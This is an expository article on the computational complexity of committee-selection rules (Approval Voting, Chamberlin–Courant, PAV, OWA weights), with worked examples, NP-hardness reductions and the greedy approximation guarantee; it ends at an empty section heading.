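# The computational complexity of choosing a committee from approvals and rankings, and its bearing on AI preference aggregation

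## Choosing a set of items for a group

Multi-winner voting, or committee selection, chooses a fixed number of items for a group whose members want different things. The items may be members of a parliament, journals for a university library or the results on the first page of a search engine. Researchers study it mainly in computational social choice, a field between computer science and economics, where they ask which set would serve the group best and how long a computer would need to find it.

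*Finding a Collective Set of Items* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang, 2014) gives the example of an airline choosing films for all the passengers on a plane whose entertainment system holds only k films. Even if the airline knows exactly how much each passenger likes each film, it does not know how much a passenger gets out of a *set* of films. Someone who watches one film and falls asleep needs only a single favourite, while someone who stays awake all night cares about every film on the list. These two kinds of passenger call for different sets, and the problems of computing those sets differ greatly in difficulty.

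### From single items to a whole set

The general model has n agents and m items. An agent is any party whose utility counts. It is usually a person, but it can be a program or a single objective. For example, *Multi-Winner Elections* (Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar, 2007) mentions a 1999 film recommender that treated one user's conflicting tastes as separate voters. A committee is a chosen set of exactly k items, which need not be people. Each agent has an *intrinsic utility* for each item, a non-negative number that measures how much the item alone is worth to that agent.

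To get from there to the value of a whole committee, Skowron and colleagues borrow a tool from decision theory, the ordered weighted average (OWA). Take one agent's utilities for the k chosen items and sort them from best to worst, so that x₁ is the highest and xₖ the lowest. Then multiply each by a fixed weight and add up:

utility of the committee for one agent = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₖxₖ

The *total utility* of the committee is the sum of these values over all n agents, and the task is to find the committee with the highest total. The word "average" is a little loose, because the weights need not sum to 1. Their scale doesn't affect which committee wins, since doubling all the weights simply doubles every committee's score.

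A weight is how much use an agent makes of its first, second or third favourite among the chosen items. For films, it is easiest to read as the probability that a passenger watches the film. With weights of 1, 0, 0, passengers watch only their favourite, and with 1, 1, 1 they watch all three. With 1, 0.6, 0.2, they certainly watch their favourite, and they watch the second with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.2. Weights depend on each agent's own ranking, so the same film can have a weight of 1 for one passenger and 0.2 for another.

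Skowron and colleagues also derive weights for situations involving uncertainty. If a passenger is equally likely to watch zero, one, two or three films, the chance of watching at least one is 3/4, at least two 1/2, and all three 1/4, so the weights are proportional to 3, 2, 1. In a library, any journal may be out on loan. If each journal is missing with probability q and a reader takes the best one still there, the second favourite matters only if the first is missing, and the third only if both of the others are, so the weights are 1, q, q².

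### Approvals, rankings and three rules

Few people can say that a film is worth 4.7 to them, so much of the research uses cruder input. An *approval ballot* is the set of items that an agent likes; each item in the set is worth 1 to that agent and every other item is worth 0. Lackner and Skowron (2022), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, point out that this takes much less mental effort than a complete ranking. When agents rank the items, each rank is usually converted to a *Borda utility*, which is the number of items, m, minus the rank. Among six films, the top one is worth 5 and the last one 0.

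Skowron and colleagues give a small example, using Borda utilities, in which changing only the weights changes the best committee. Six agents choose three films from six. Three agents rank the films 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 4; two rank them 6, 1, 4, 3, 5, 2; and one ranks them 5, 4, 2, 3, 6, 1. Under weights 1, 1, 1 the best committee is films 1, 2 and 3. Under 1, 0, 0 it is films 1, 5 and 6, which gives every agent its favourite. Under 2, 1, 0 it is films 1, 2 and 6. The first five agents then get 2 × 5 + 4 = 14 each and the last gets 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, for a total of 77.

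With approval ballots, an agent's sorted utilities are a run of ones followed by zeros, so an agent who approves t items in the committee gets the sum of the first t weights. A *Thiele rule*, named after the Danish astronomer and mathematician Thorvald Thiele, takes approval ballots and picks the committee with the highest total, using weights that never increase from one position to the next.

Most of what follows concerns a few rules in this family. *Approval Voting* (AV) has weights 1, 1, 1, and so on, so it picks the k most approved items. The *Chamberlin–Courant* rule (CC) has weights 1, 0, 0, and so on. Approved items after an agent's first add nothing, so CC picks a committee that gives at least one approved item to as many agents as possible. *Proportional Approval Voting* (PAV) lies between them, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on.

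In a small example, ten agents choose a committee of three from seven items. Six agents approve a, b and c; three approve d, e and f; and one approves only g. Lackner and Skowron use a similar example with a hundred voters.

| Committee | AV score | CC score | PAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | **18** | 6 | 11 |
| a, b, d | 15 | 9 | **12** |
| a, d, e | 12 | 9 | 10.5 |
| a, d, g | 10 | **10** | 10 |

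AV picks a, b and c, which have 18 approvals in total, all from the same six agents. The other four agents get no item they approve. CC picks one item from each group, so all ten agents get an item they approve, but a group of one gets as many seats as a group of six. PAV picks two items from the first group and one from the second. Six agents then have a utility of 1 + 1/2 each and three have a utility of 1 each, for a total of 12, compared with 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11 for a, b and c.

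PAV chooses two items for the group of six and one for the group of three because those items add the most points. For the group of six, a first item adds 6 points, a second adds 3 and a third adds 2. For the group of three, the additions are 3, 1.5 and 1, and for the single agent the only addition is 1. The three largest additions are therefore 6, 3 and 3. D'Hondt's method of 1878 shares out parliamentary seats among party lists in the same way: it divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the seats to the largest results. Janson (2016), in *Phragmén's and Thiele's Election Methods*, shows that the PAV weights give the same result as D'Hondt whenever every voter backs exactly one list, and PAV is proportional in this sense.

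The same calculation works for any other weights that start at 1 and never increase. A second item for the big group beats g once 6α₂ exceeds 1, and a third beats d once 6α₃ exceeds 3. So the best committee changes when the second weight passes 1/6 and again when the third passes 1/2. In the library example, if one journal in ten is out on loan, the library should buy one title for each group of readers. If one in three is out, it should buy the PAV set. If three in four are out, it should buy a, b and c, because the largest group needs the spares.

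### What the model takes for granted

The first assumption is that utilities are comparable between agents. Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang (2015) explain in *Finding a Collective Set of Items*, a shorter conference version of the same work, that under this assumption an agent whose utility for an item is twice another agent's likes the item twice as much. Few people would defend this claim about real passengers. Approval ballots arbitrarily give every approval a value of 1, whether it comes from an enthusiast who ticks a single film or from someone who ticks nearly all of them. Borda utilities fix the step between neighbouring ranks just as arbitrarily.

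The model also treats items as separable, meaning that an item's intrinsic utility does not depend on what else is in the set. The weights allow only one kind of dependence, by letting a third film that an agent likes count for less than the first. A voter cannot express that two candidates would work well together, as Lackner and Skowron note, or that they should never sit on the same committee. A passenger cannot report that the second part of a trilogy is useless without the first. Approval ballots lose more information, because a missing tick may mean indifference or strong dislike and the rule treats both the same.

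Adding up utilities allows a large gain for some agents to outweigh a total loss for others. In the ten-agent example, the agent who approves g loses out under both AV and PAV. Judging a committee by its worst-off agent instead would force one item from each group here. Whether a tenth of the agents should get a third of the seats probably depends on whether they are choosing films or a parliament. Skowron and colleagues use the sum, and remark that their early attempts at the worst-off version suggested it is even harder to compute.

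### Where the rules came from

Thiele published the whole family in 1895. In Janson's account, Thiele supposed that a voter who sees n approved candidates elected feels a satisfaction f(n), and proposed electing the set with the greatest total satisfaction. Thiele thought the right f depends on what the election is for. In a governing body, each additional member matters as much as the first, which gives AV. A committee investigating a question doesn't need several people with the same opinion, which gives CC. For the representatives of a society, Thiele wanted something in between and chose the weights of PAV.

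Janson also reports an objection to this from a later writer, Tenow: Thiele seems to have judged the methods by their results and then picked a satisfaction function that would produce them, so the "satisfaction" is a fiction. That looks right for PAV, since nobody measured voters and found that a second representative pleases them half as much as the first. The airline's weights, however, are claims about what passengers do, and the airline could check them against viewing records. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but falling short of the best score means something different in each. An airline whose films reach 95 percent of the best total has lost a twentieth of something passengers enjoy, while a parliament's having 95 percent of the best PAV score doesn't show whether any voter is worse off.

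CC is named after Chamberlin and Courant, who independently rediscovered it in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions* (1983). They presented it as a variant of the Borda rule that selects "a maximally representative body", with Borda utilities where Thiele had used approvals. To keep a small group from having too much power through a large share of the seats, they gave each elected member as many votes in the assembly as the number of voters that member represents. In the ten-agent example, a would cast six votes, d three and g one. Simmons reinvented PAV in 2001 and gave it its present name.

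### Why the best committee is hard to find

Thiele recognized that his exact rule was impractical to apply by hand. With 30 candidates for 10 seats, it requires scoring 30,045,015 possible committees. He therefore proposed shortcuts, such as filling the seats one at a time, each time with the candidate who adds most to the committee's score. Sweden never used the exact rule, but from 1909 to 1922 it used a version of this shortcut to distribute seats within parties.

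A modern computer can easily score thirty million committees, but the number grows quickly. For m items and k seats, there are m!/(k!(m − k)!) possible committees, which is 17,310,309,456,440 when m = 100 and k = 10. A machine that scores a billion committees a second would need almost five hours to score them all. With 20 seats instead of 10, it would need about 17,000 years.

In the ten-agent example, the groups do not overlap, so one can list what each item adds and choose the items that add the most, without trying all the committees. This does not work for real ballots, which overlap. If some of the agents who like b also like d, the value of d depends on whether b is already in, so the items no longer have fixed values to list. Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that a cleverer method can handle this.

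The theory counts an algorithm as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" is quick to check given the right evidence, even if that evidence is hard to find. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with a Sudoku puzzle, which is slow to solve but quick to check. Deciding whether some committee reaches a total of at least t is similar. A committee that reaches t can be checked by adding up the scores, but no comparably short proof is known in general for showing that no committee does.

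A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all of them. To prove that a committee problem is NP-hard, researchers take a problem already known to be NP-hard and show how to quickly rewrite any instance of it as a question about committees. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes one of these classic problems, which is to find 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups.

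Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible either. Whether one exists depends on whether P equals NP, which is an open question, and every hardness result for committees is conditional on the answer. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Fortnow points out that even if P and NP differ, existing solvers may work well on the instances that people care about. Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar (2007), in *On the complexity of achieving proportional representation*, had already considered this objection but argued that an election whose result takes centuries to compute is unacceptable, however rarely it happens. That argument is strong for a parliament but weaker for an airline choosing films, which can use a slightly worse set if the best one takes too long to find.

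An *approximation ratio* is the share of the best possible score that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach on every input. In the ten-agent example, an algorithm that returned a, b and c for PAV would reach 11/12 of the best score, about 92 percent. Its ratio could still be far lower, since it might do much worse on other ballots. Even a set with a high share of the best score can be much worse for some agents. Choosing a, b and c instead of a, b and d lowers the score by a twelfth, but leaves three agents with no item they approve.

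The best one can usually hope for with an NP-hard problem is a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*, or PTAS. This is a family of polynomial-time algorithms, one for each approximation ratio below 1. The exponent of the polynomial may grow as the ratio approaches 1, so a PTAS could need m¹⁰ steps to guarantee 90 percent of the optimal value and m¹⁰⁰ steps to guarantee 99 percent.

Another approach is to compute the exact answer and rely on some quantity in the input being small. If k is fixed, trying every committee takes polynomial time, as Procaccia and colleagues note, because there are at most mᵏ of them. But with 100 items and 10 seats that bound is 10²⁰, so polynomial time in this sense doesn't guarantee a practical algorithm. *Fixed-parameter tractable* (FPT) is a stricter standard. The running time may grow very quickly with one named quantity, such as k, but the exponent on the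 input size must not depend on that quantity. An algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × m² steps meets this standard, and would need only about ten million steps for the same 100 items and 10 seats.

The complexity of these rules became a research subject more than a century after Thiele's count. Potthoff and Brams showed in 1998 how to compute CC winners by integer programming, which is slow in the worst case. A 1979 proof about where to place k facilities so that customers travel as little as possible already implied that CC is NP-hard for general utilities, if one reads facilities as candidates and distance as dissatisfaction. Procaccia and colleagues therefore overstated slightly when they wrote in their 2007 conference paper that nobody had yet studied computational questions about elections with several winners, as their own journal article makes clear. They showed that CC stays NP-hard even when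 every agent only approves or disapproves of each candidate. *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation* (Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann, 2014) then examined which quantities, when small, make CC and a related rule tractable. Skowron and colleagues extended the hardness result to every family of weights that never increases and is not constant, which covers every Thiele rule except AV.

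## Counting every approval, and the first hard cases

Approval Voting is easy to compute because a committee's total score is the sum of separate scores for its items. An agent's utility for a committee is the number of its items that the agent approves, so adding up utilities over all agents gives the same total as adding up the approvals for each chosen item. The algorithm that Lackner and Skowron give therefore counts the approvals for each item and takes the k items with the most. For 1,000 agents and 100 items, that means checking 100,000 possible approvals and sorting 100 numbers.

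The same method works for Borda utilities or any other numbers, since one can add up each item's utilities and sort the sums. But it requires equal weights. With unequal weights, an item's contribution can depend on the rest of the committee, so sorting items by score is no longer enough. The proofs below show that for almost all unequal weights, no fast method works unless P equals NP.

### A committee with something for everyone

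The proofs start from Vertex Cover, a classic NP-hard problem. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by lines, called edges. Given a graph and a number k, the problem is to decide whether some k vertices touch every edge. This is like deciding whether k guards can stand at junctions in a building so that every corridor has a guard at at least one end.

Vertex Cover becomes a committee problem if each vertex is an item and each edge is an agent who approves the two items at its ends. Under CC, an agent adds one point if the committee contains at least one of those two items, so a committee's score is the number of edges it touches. The score equals the number of agents exactly when the committee is a vertex cover. Anyone with a fast algorithm for CC could therefore solve Vertex Cover quickly by translating the graph, computing the best committee and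 checking whether every agent approves at least one of its items.

Take the path a–b–c–d, which has three edges. The three agents approve {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}, and there are two seats.

| Committee | CC score | PAV score | AV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| a, c | **3** | 3 | 3 |
| a, d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b, c | **3** | **3.5** | **4** |
| b, d | **3** | 3 | 3 |
| c, d | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

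The three committees with a CC score of 3 are the three vertex covers of size two. The committee {a, b} misses the edge c–d, so the third agent approves no one on it. With only one seat, the best score is 2, so no single vertex covers the path.

Real agents approve more than two items. *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* (2022) points out that with ballots of any size, deciding whether CC can serve everyone is exactly the Hitting Set problem, which is to decide whether some k elements include at least one from each given set. Vertex Cover is the special case in which every set has two elements.

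### When a second approval also counts

The translation needs more care for PAV, because agents with two chosen items add extra points. Suppose four items are joined to one another by all six possible edges, and two further items are joined by a single edge. The seven edges are the agents, and there are four seats. Choosing the first four items gives six agents 1.5 points each and the seventh none, for a total of 9. Serving all seven agents requires three of the first four items and one of the other two, which scores only 8.5. The best PAV committee is therefore not a vertex cover, even though a vertex cover of four items exists.

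Skowron and colleagues avoid this by using only graphs in which every vertex has exactly three edges. Vertex Cover is still NP-hard on these graphs, as Alimonti and Kann had shown. Every item now has three supporters, so any s items collect 3s approvals between them. If the committee serves c agents, then 3s − c of them have two chosen items, and the total is

α₁c + α₂(3s − c) = 3sα₂ + (α₁ − α₂)c

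The first term on the right is the same for every committee of size s. If α₁ > α₂, the best committee is the one that serves the most agents, and it serves all of them exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of size s. This proves that PAV is NP-hard, as is every other rule whose second weight is lower than its first.

Some weights stay level at first and drop later. If passengers watch two films, for example, the weights are 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. Let p be a position at which the weights drop, so that αₚ is greater than αₚ₊₁. Skowron and colleagues add p − 1 *dummy items*, which every agent approves, and p − 1 extra seats to hold them. The dummies use up each agent's first p − 1 weights, and the vertices then compete for αₚ and αₚ₊₁ just as they did for α₁ and α₂. A vertex cover of size s exists exactly when some committee reaches a total of

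n(α₁ + … + αₚ) + (3s − n)αₚ₊₁

On the path, weights of 1, 1, 0 call for one dummy, e, and a third seat. The agents now approve {a, b, e}, {b, c, e} and {c, d, e}. The committee {b, c, e} gives each of them at least two approved items, of which two count, for a total of 6. The committee {a, b, e} gives the third agent only one and scores 5, and so does {a, b, c}, which leaves out the dummy. Only e together with a vertex cover reaches 6. (The path's vertices don't all have the same number of edges, but that doesn't matter here because the third weight is 0.)

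### Ignoring only the least-liked item

Among non-increasing weights of 1 and 0, the weights 1, …, 1, 0 are the closest to AV without being AV itself. Each agent counts all its chosen items except the one it likes least. Dummy items don't help prove hardness for these weights. Because the drop comes just before the last seat, the dummies would fill all but two seats, and checking whether two vertices cover a graph is easy.

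Skowron and colleagues therefore use two opposed agents for each edge. One approves the two items at the ends of the edge, and the other approves every item except those two. With k seats, where k is at least 3, an edge's two agents get the following utilities:

| Ends of the edge on the committee | Agent who approves the ends | Agent who approves the rest | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | k − 1 | k − 1 |
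| one | 1 | k − 1 | k |
| both | 2 | k − 2 | k |

If neither end of an edge is on the committee, the second agent approves all k chosen items, but only k − 1 of them count. Each edge the committee misses therefore lowers the total by one point. A graph with n edges has a vertex cover of size k exactly when some committee reaches a total of nk.

The longer path a–b–c–d–e–f has five edges and so ten agents. With three seats, the committee {b, d, e} touches every edge and scores 5 × 3 = 15. The committee {a, b, c} misses the edges d–e and e–f and scores 13.

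AV gives these two committees the same score, as it does every committee, because the two opposed agents always approve k chosen items between them. On approval ballots, the weights 1, …, 1, 0 give the AV score minus one point for each agent who approves the entire committee, and this small correction is the only source of the difficulty. Skowron and colleagues call the hardness result "quite surprising" compared with the easy algorithm for AV. The result applies only to finding the exact optimum. Even a committee that misses every edge gets (k − 1)/k of the best possible total here, and these weights have a PTAS.

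### All weights that fall

The general theorem covers a *family* of weights, which has one list for each committee size k, such as 1, 0 for two seats and 1, 1, 0 for three. Skowron and colleagues prove that if every list in the family is non-increasing and not constant, finding the best committee is NP-hard, even on approval ballots.

Their proof combines the two constructions. To test whether a graph has a vertex cover of size s, it uses the family's weights for 2s seats, which must drop somewhere. If they drop at one of the first s positions, the proof uses dummy items as before. Filler items take any leftover seats, and each filler has 2n extra agents who approve it, enough to guarantee it a seat. If the weights stay level through the first half and drop only later, the proof uses the opposed pairs of agents, with enough dummies to move the drop to the right place. The reduction therefore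 works for every such family, however gently its weights fall. Finding the best committee under weights of 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on is NP-hard, as it is for CC, although the AV committee would then be almost as good as the best one.

Skowron and colleagues conjecture that constant weights are the only natural family with a fast algorithm. They explain in a footnote why the conjecture can't cover all families. Ladner's theorem says that if P and NP differ, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-hard. One can build a family of weights with this in-between status by alternating between AV weights and CC weights over very long stretches of committee sizes. The CC stretches are long enough to rule out every fast algorithm. The AV stretches are so long that any attempt to translate an NP-hard problem into this one would keep producing committee sizes where the answer is easy to compute. This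 doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, since the family's weights are constant for some committee sizes.

### A second proof for PAV

Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2014), in *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, independently proved that PAV is NP-hard. Earlier literature had only described the rule as "computationally demanding". Their proof uses Independent Set, the problem of finding t vertices with no edge between any two of them. The hard part is deciding whether a committee can avoid serving any agent twice, rather than whether it can serve every agent at least once, as in the Vertex Cover proof.

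Again, each edge is an agent who approves the two vertices it joins. Let D be the largest number of edges at any vertex. A vertex with fewer edges gets extra agents until it has D supporters, and each extra agent approves that vertex and a dummy item that nobody else approves. An item can then add at most D points to a committee's score, and it adds all D only if none of its supporters already has a chosen item. A committee of t items therefore scores D × t exactly when no two of its items share a supporter, which means the committee is an independent set.

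On the path a–b–c–d, D is 2, so a and d each get one extra agent. With two seats, the committees {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, d} each score 4. The committee {b, c}, which had the highest PAV score without the extra agents, scores 3.5 because the agent for b–c approves both items. Aziz and colleagues note that the argument also works for other rules, as long as an agent's second approved item counts for less than the first.

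In their proof, the committee has the same size as the independent set, so the difficulty of finding small independent sets carries over to finding small committees. Under the standard assumption that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ, no algorithm for PAV is fixed-parameter tractable in the committee size k. The exponent on the number of items in the running time has to grow with k, even if every agent approves only two items. A translation from Vertex Cover couldn't have shown this, because Vertex Cover is itself fixed-parameter tractable in k.

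### How little it takes

In the graphs with three edges at every vertex, each item has exactly three supporters and each agent approves exactly two items. CC and PAV are therefore NP-hard even when ballots are this sparse and regular. Approval counts can't help choose between the items, because every item has the same count.

Two small elections, each with six items numbered 1 to 6, nine agents and three seats, show what causes the difference. In the first, every agent approves one odd and one even item, and each of the nine combinations occurs once. Choosing the three odd items gives every agent exactly one approved item, for a PAV score of 9. In the second, the agents approve the pairs 12, 13, 23, 45, 46, 56, 14, 25 and 36. Each item again has three supporters, but any three items include two from the group 1, 2, 3 or two from the group 4, 5, 6. Those two share a supporter, so the best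 PAV score is 8.5. This is easy to check by hand with six items, but with thousands, telling the two kinds of election apart is as hard as any problem in NP.

Neither number can go any lower. If each agent approves only one item, the second weight never comes into play, and every Thiele rule picks the same committees as AV, apart from ties. If each item has at most two supporters, Lassota and Sornat (2026), in *Algorithms for Structured Elections under Thiele Voting Rules*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for every Thiele rule, which settled an open question about PAV. If an item has only one supporter, one can add a dummy agent who contributes nothing to the score as the second. Any k items then collect exactly 2k approvals, so one can enforce the committee size by counting approvals instead of items. The problem then has the same form as pairing up the vertices of a graph, which has long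 had fast algorithms.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, is roughly that certain basic logic problems take a number of steps exponential in their size. Under this hypothesis, *Near-Tight Algorithms* proves that for every Thiele rule except AV, the worst-case time must grow exponentially with the number of items. Trying every committee also takes exponential time, so a better algorithm can at most lower the base of the exponential. The proof again starts from Independent Set on graphs with three edges at every vertex. The translation produces only a fixed number more items than the graph has vertices, so the exponential lower bound for Independent Set carries over.

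### Ordinary ballots

All of these proofs use specially constructed elections, so they give little indication of whether a given city or airline will ever have to solve a hard one. Experiments suggest that most will not.

*How to Sample Approval Elections?* (2022) measured how long a general-purpose optimization solver took to find exact PAV committees. The real data came from 44 participatory budgeting elections, in which residents vote on projects for their city to fund. Each election was cut down to 50 projects and 1,000 voters, and the solver took less than a second for each on a single processor core. The slowest case, a random election in which each of 1,000 voters approved each of 100 items independently with probability 0.3, took 25 minutes on 13 cores.

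Solving times vary similarly for rankings. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) applied PAV's weights to rankings in 480 artificial elections, each with 100 agents and 100 items. The quickest election took under two seconds to solve and the slowest took five hours. When agents ranked the items along a single left-to-right line, solving times averaged about 4 to 12 seconds, depending on how the experimenters generated the rankings. When every ranking was equally likely, the average was 156 seconds. The ten slowest elections all came from one model, which places agents and items at random on a high-dimensional sphere and has each agent rank the items by distance. In general, the solver took longest when the agents' rankings had little in common.

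Structure in the ballots helps in practice even where there is no theoretical guarantee of speed. Suppose agents and items are points on a map, and each agent approves the items within some distance of it. Lackner and Skowron report a result by Godziszewski and colleagues that CC and PAV are still NP-hard on such ballots. Yet the solver in the 2022 experiments finished elections of this kind in under a second, so randomly drawn maps don't seem to be among the hard cases.

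*Beyond the Worst Case* (Xia and Zheng, 2022) shows that CC can remain hard when rankings are noisy, depending on where the noise falls. In the paper's model, an adversary chooses a probability distribution for each agent's ranking, and the actual rankings are then drawn at random. CC remains hard if the draw usually preserves the top of each ranking, even when the order of all the other items is completely random. (The proof assumes that NP differs from ZPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve without error in polynomial time on average.) The adversary can put a hard election in the top places and let the noise scramble filler items at the bottom, which barely affect CC. The theorem does not cover noise in the top places, but it does apply to people who are sure of their few favourites and vague about everything else, as many real voters are.

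An organizer who counts approvals can expect an immediate result for any number of ballots. With PAV or CC, the only way to find out how long the solver will take is to time it on ballots like the expected ones. It would be wise to decide before the vote what happens if the solver doesn't finish in time.

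## Giving each agent at least one approved item

For CC on approval ballots, an organizer whose solver runs out of time can use a simple method that takes almost no time and always reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible score. No fast method can guarantee more unless P equals NP. Both results come from research on *maximum coverage*, the problem of choosing k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible.

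As *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) notes, CC on approval ballots is the same problem under other names:

| Maximum coverage | CC on approval ballots |
|---|---|
| element | agent |
| set | item, seen as the set of agents who approve it |
| k chosen sets | committee |
| covered element | agent who approves at least one chosen item |
| number of covered elements | CC score |
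| size of a set | number of approvals an item has |
| number of sets containing an element | number of items an agent approves |

The rewriting works in both directions and changes no scores, so every algorithm or hardness result for one problem also applies to the other.

### One seat at a time

The *greedy algorithm* fills the seats one by one. In each round it adds the item approved by the most agents who don't yet have an approved item on the committee, and it never removes an item.

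Suppose we are choosing two items for six agents to share. Agents 1, 2 and 3 approve item a, agents 4, 5 and 6 approve b, and agents 2, 3, 4 and 5 approve c. The greedy algorithm starts with c, which serves four agents. Two of them also approve a and the other two also approve b, so adding either item serves only one more agent, for a total of five. Choosing a and b would have served all six. AV also picks c, which has the most approvals, and one of the others, so it too serves only five.

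With 1,000 agents, 100 items and 10 seats, the greedy algorithm needs about a million checks of whether an agent approves an item, instead of scoring all 17 trillion possible committees.

### The guarantee

The greedy algorithm can miss the best score, but only by a limited amount, because the CC score is *submodular*, meaning that an item adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. A new item adds only the agents who are still unserved, and a larger committee leaves fewer of them. In the example, a adds three agents to an empty committee but only one if c has already been chosen. The score also never falls when the committee grows.

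Let OPT be the score of the best committee, and suppose the greedy algorithm has reached a score of g so far.

1. Add the k items of the best committee to the greedy set, one after another. The result contains the whole best committee, so its score is at least OPT, and the k additions together gain at least OPT − g.
2. At least one of these additions must therefore gain (OPT − g)/k or more.
3. By submodularity, that item would gain at least as much if it were added to the greedy set directly, before any of the others.
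4. The greedy algorithm takes the item with the largest gain, so its next choice also gains at least (OPT − g)/k.

Each round thus closes at least 1/k of the remaining distance to OPT. After k rounds, the distance is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT, which is less than OPT/e, where e is about 2.718. The greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best score, or about 63.2 percent. The same formula gives a higher guarantee for small committees: 75 percent for two seats, 70.4 percent for three and 65.1 percent for ten. Nemhauser and colleagues proved the guarantee for submodular functions in general, and Feige's *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998) gives a short proof for coverage.

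For two seats, four agents are enough to reach the worst case. Let agents 1 and 2 approve a, agents 3 and 4 approve b, and agents 1 and 3 approve c. All three items have two approvals. If the algorithm breaks the tie by choosing c first, its two items serve three of the four agents, which is 75 percent of the best score.

The guarantee is a share of the best possible score, which may be low. If the best committee serves only 60 percent of the agents, the greedy algorithm might serve as few as 38 percent.

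An organizer can often establish a stronger guarantee for a particular greedy committee than the general one. The first and third steps imply that the best score is at most the greedy score plus the k largest gains available from adding single items. Suppose a greedy committee of ten serves 940 out of 1,000 agents, and no remaining item would serve more than three new ones. Then no committee of ten can serve more than 970, so the greedy committee has at least 96.9 percent of the best score.

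### The same proof for other weights

The four steps used only the facts that the score is submodular and never falls as items are added. Skowron and colleagues prove that both are true for all non-increasing weights and any non-negative utilities, so the greedy algorithm has the same guarantee in those cases. In each round, it adds the item that raises the total utility most.

Their proof splits the weights into simpler ones. Call the sum of an agent's utilities for its ℓ favourite chosen items its "best ℓ" score. With three seats, the PAV weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 are a mixture of three such scores:

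(1, 1/2, 1/3) = 1/2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1/6 × (1, 1, 0) + 1/3 × (1, 1, 1)

In general, the best ℓ score has coefficient αℓ − αℓ₊₁, except for the last one, which has coefficient αₖ. These coefficients are all non-negative because the weights are non-increasing. A sum of submodular functions with non-negative coefficients is also submodular, so we only need to check that each best ℓ score is submodular.

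If a passenger counts only the best two films and values the two chosen so far at 9 and 4, a new film worth 7 replaces the 4 and adds 3. If the set also contained a film worth 6, the new film would replace that one instead and add only 1. Enlarging the set never lowers the value a new film must exceed, so it never increases the new film's gain. This holds for approvals, Borda utilities and arbitrary numbers. The argument fails if a weight is higher than the one before it, because one of the coefficients is then negative.

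Skowron and colleagues work through an example with three agents, six items, utilities from 0 to 10 and weights 2, 1, 0. The greedy algorithm gains 48, then 28, then 8, for a total of 84. Checking all 20 possible committees confirms that 84 is the highest score.

Thiele's shortcut of filling the seats one at a time is this algorithm applied to his own rules. With the PAV weights, it is called sequential PAV and therefore always reaches at least 63.2 percent of the best PAV score. *Tight Approximation Guarantees for Concave Coverage Problems* (Barman, Fawzi and Fermé, 2020) shows that a more elaborate algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage for PAV and many other weights, but not for CC.

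### Why no fast algorithm can guarantee more

Feige proved that if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm for maximum coverage has a ratio that exceeds 1 − 1/e by any fixed margin. The proof also gives the stronger result that it is NP-hard to distinguish elections in which some committee serves everyone from elections in which no committee serves more than, say, 64 percent. Estimating the best score without finding a committee is therefore just as hard.

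The number comes from simple geometry. Suppose 27 agents form a 3 × 3 × 3 cube, and each item is approved by the nine agents in one layer, which can run in any of three directions. Three items with parallel layers cover all 27 agents. Three items with layers in different directions miss a 2 × 2 × 2 block and cover only 19 agents, or 70.4 percent. In a k-dimensional cube with k layers in each direction, k parallel layers still cover everyone, but k layers in different directions cover a share of 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ. This is the formula from the greedy guarantee, and it approaches 63.2 percent as k grows.

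A single cube is easy to solve because it is obvious which layers are parallel. Feige combines a huge number of cubes and makes each item a layer in many of them. Choosing parallel layers in every cube then requires solving 3-SAT. A 3-SAT instance is a formula made up of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can be true or false. Each clause lists three variables with a value for each, and it is met if at least one of them has its listed value. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values meets all the clauses.

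Feige starts from the PCP theorem, from the early 1990s. It implies that, for some fixed fraction, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment fails at least that fraction of the clauses. Ordinary NP-hardness of 3-SAT would not be enough, because a nearly satisfiable formula might produce an election in which some committee serves nearly everyone.

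Feige widens this small gap by imagining a verifier who questions several provers about an assignment that supposedly satisfies all the clauses. The provers cannot communicate with each other. The construction has one cube for each possible round of questions and one item for each answer a prover could give to a question. The truth values in the answer determine the direction of the item's layer, and the prover's identity determines its position. If the formula is satisfiable, all the provers can answer from the same satisfying assignment, so the layers in every cube are parallel and the committee serves every agent. If every assignment fails a fixed fraction of the clauses, the provers' answers rarely agree, however they choose them. Almost every cube then gets layers in different directions, and the committee serves little more than 63.2 percent of the agents.

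In these elections, each agent may approve any set of items. If the items can instead be ordered on a line so that each agent approves a consecutive run of them, a fast algorithm finds the exact optimum for Chamberlin–Courant (CC). With Borda utilities instead of approvals, CC has a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS).

### Whether more running time helps

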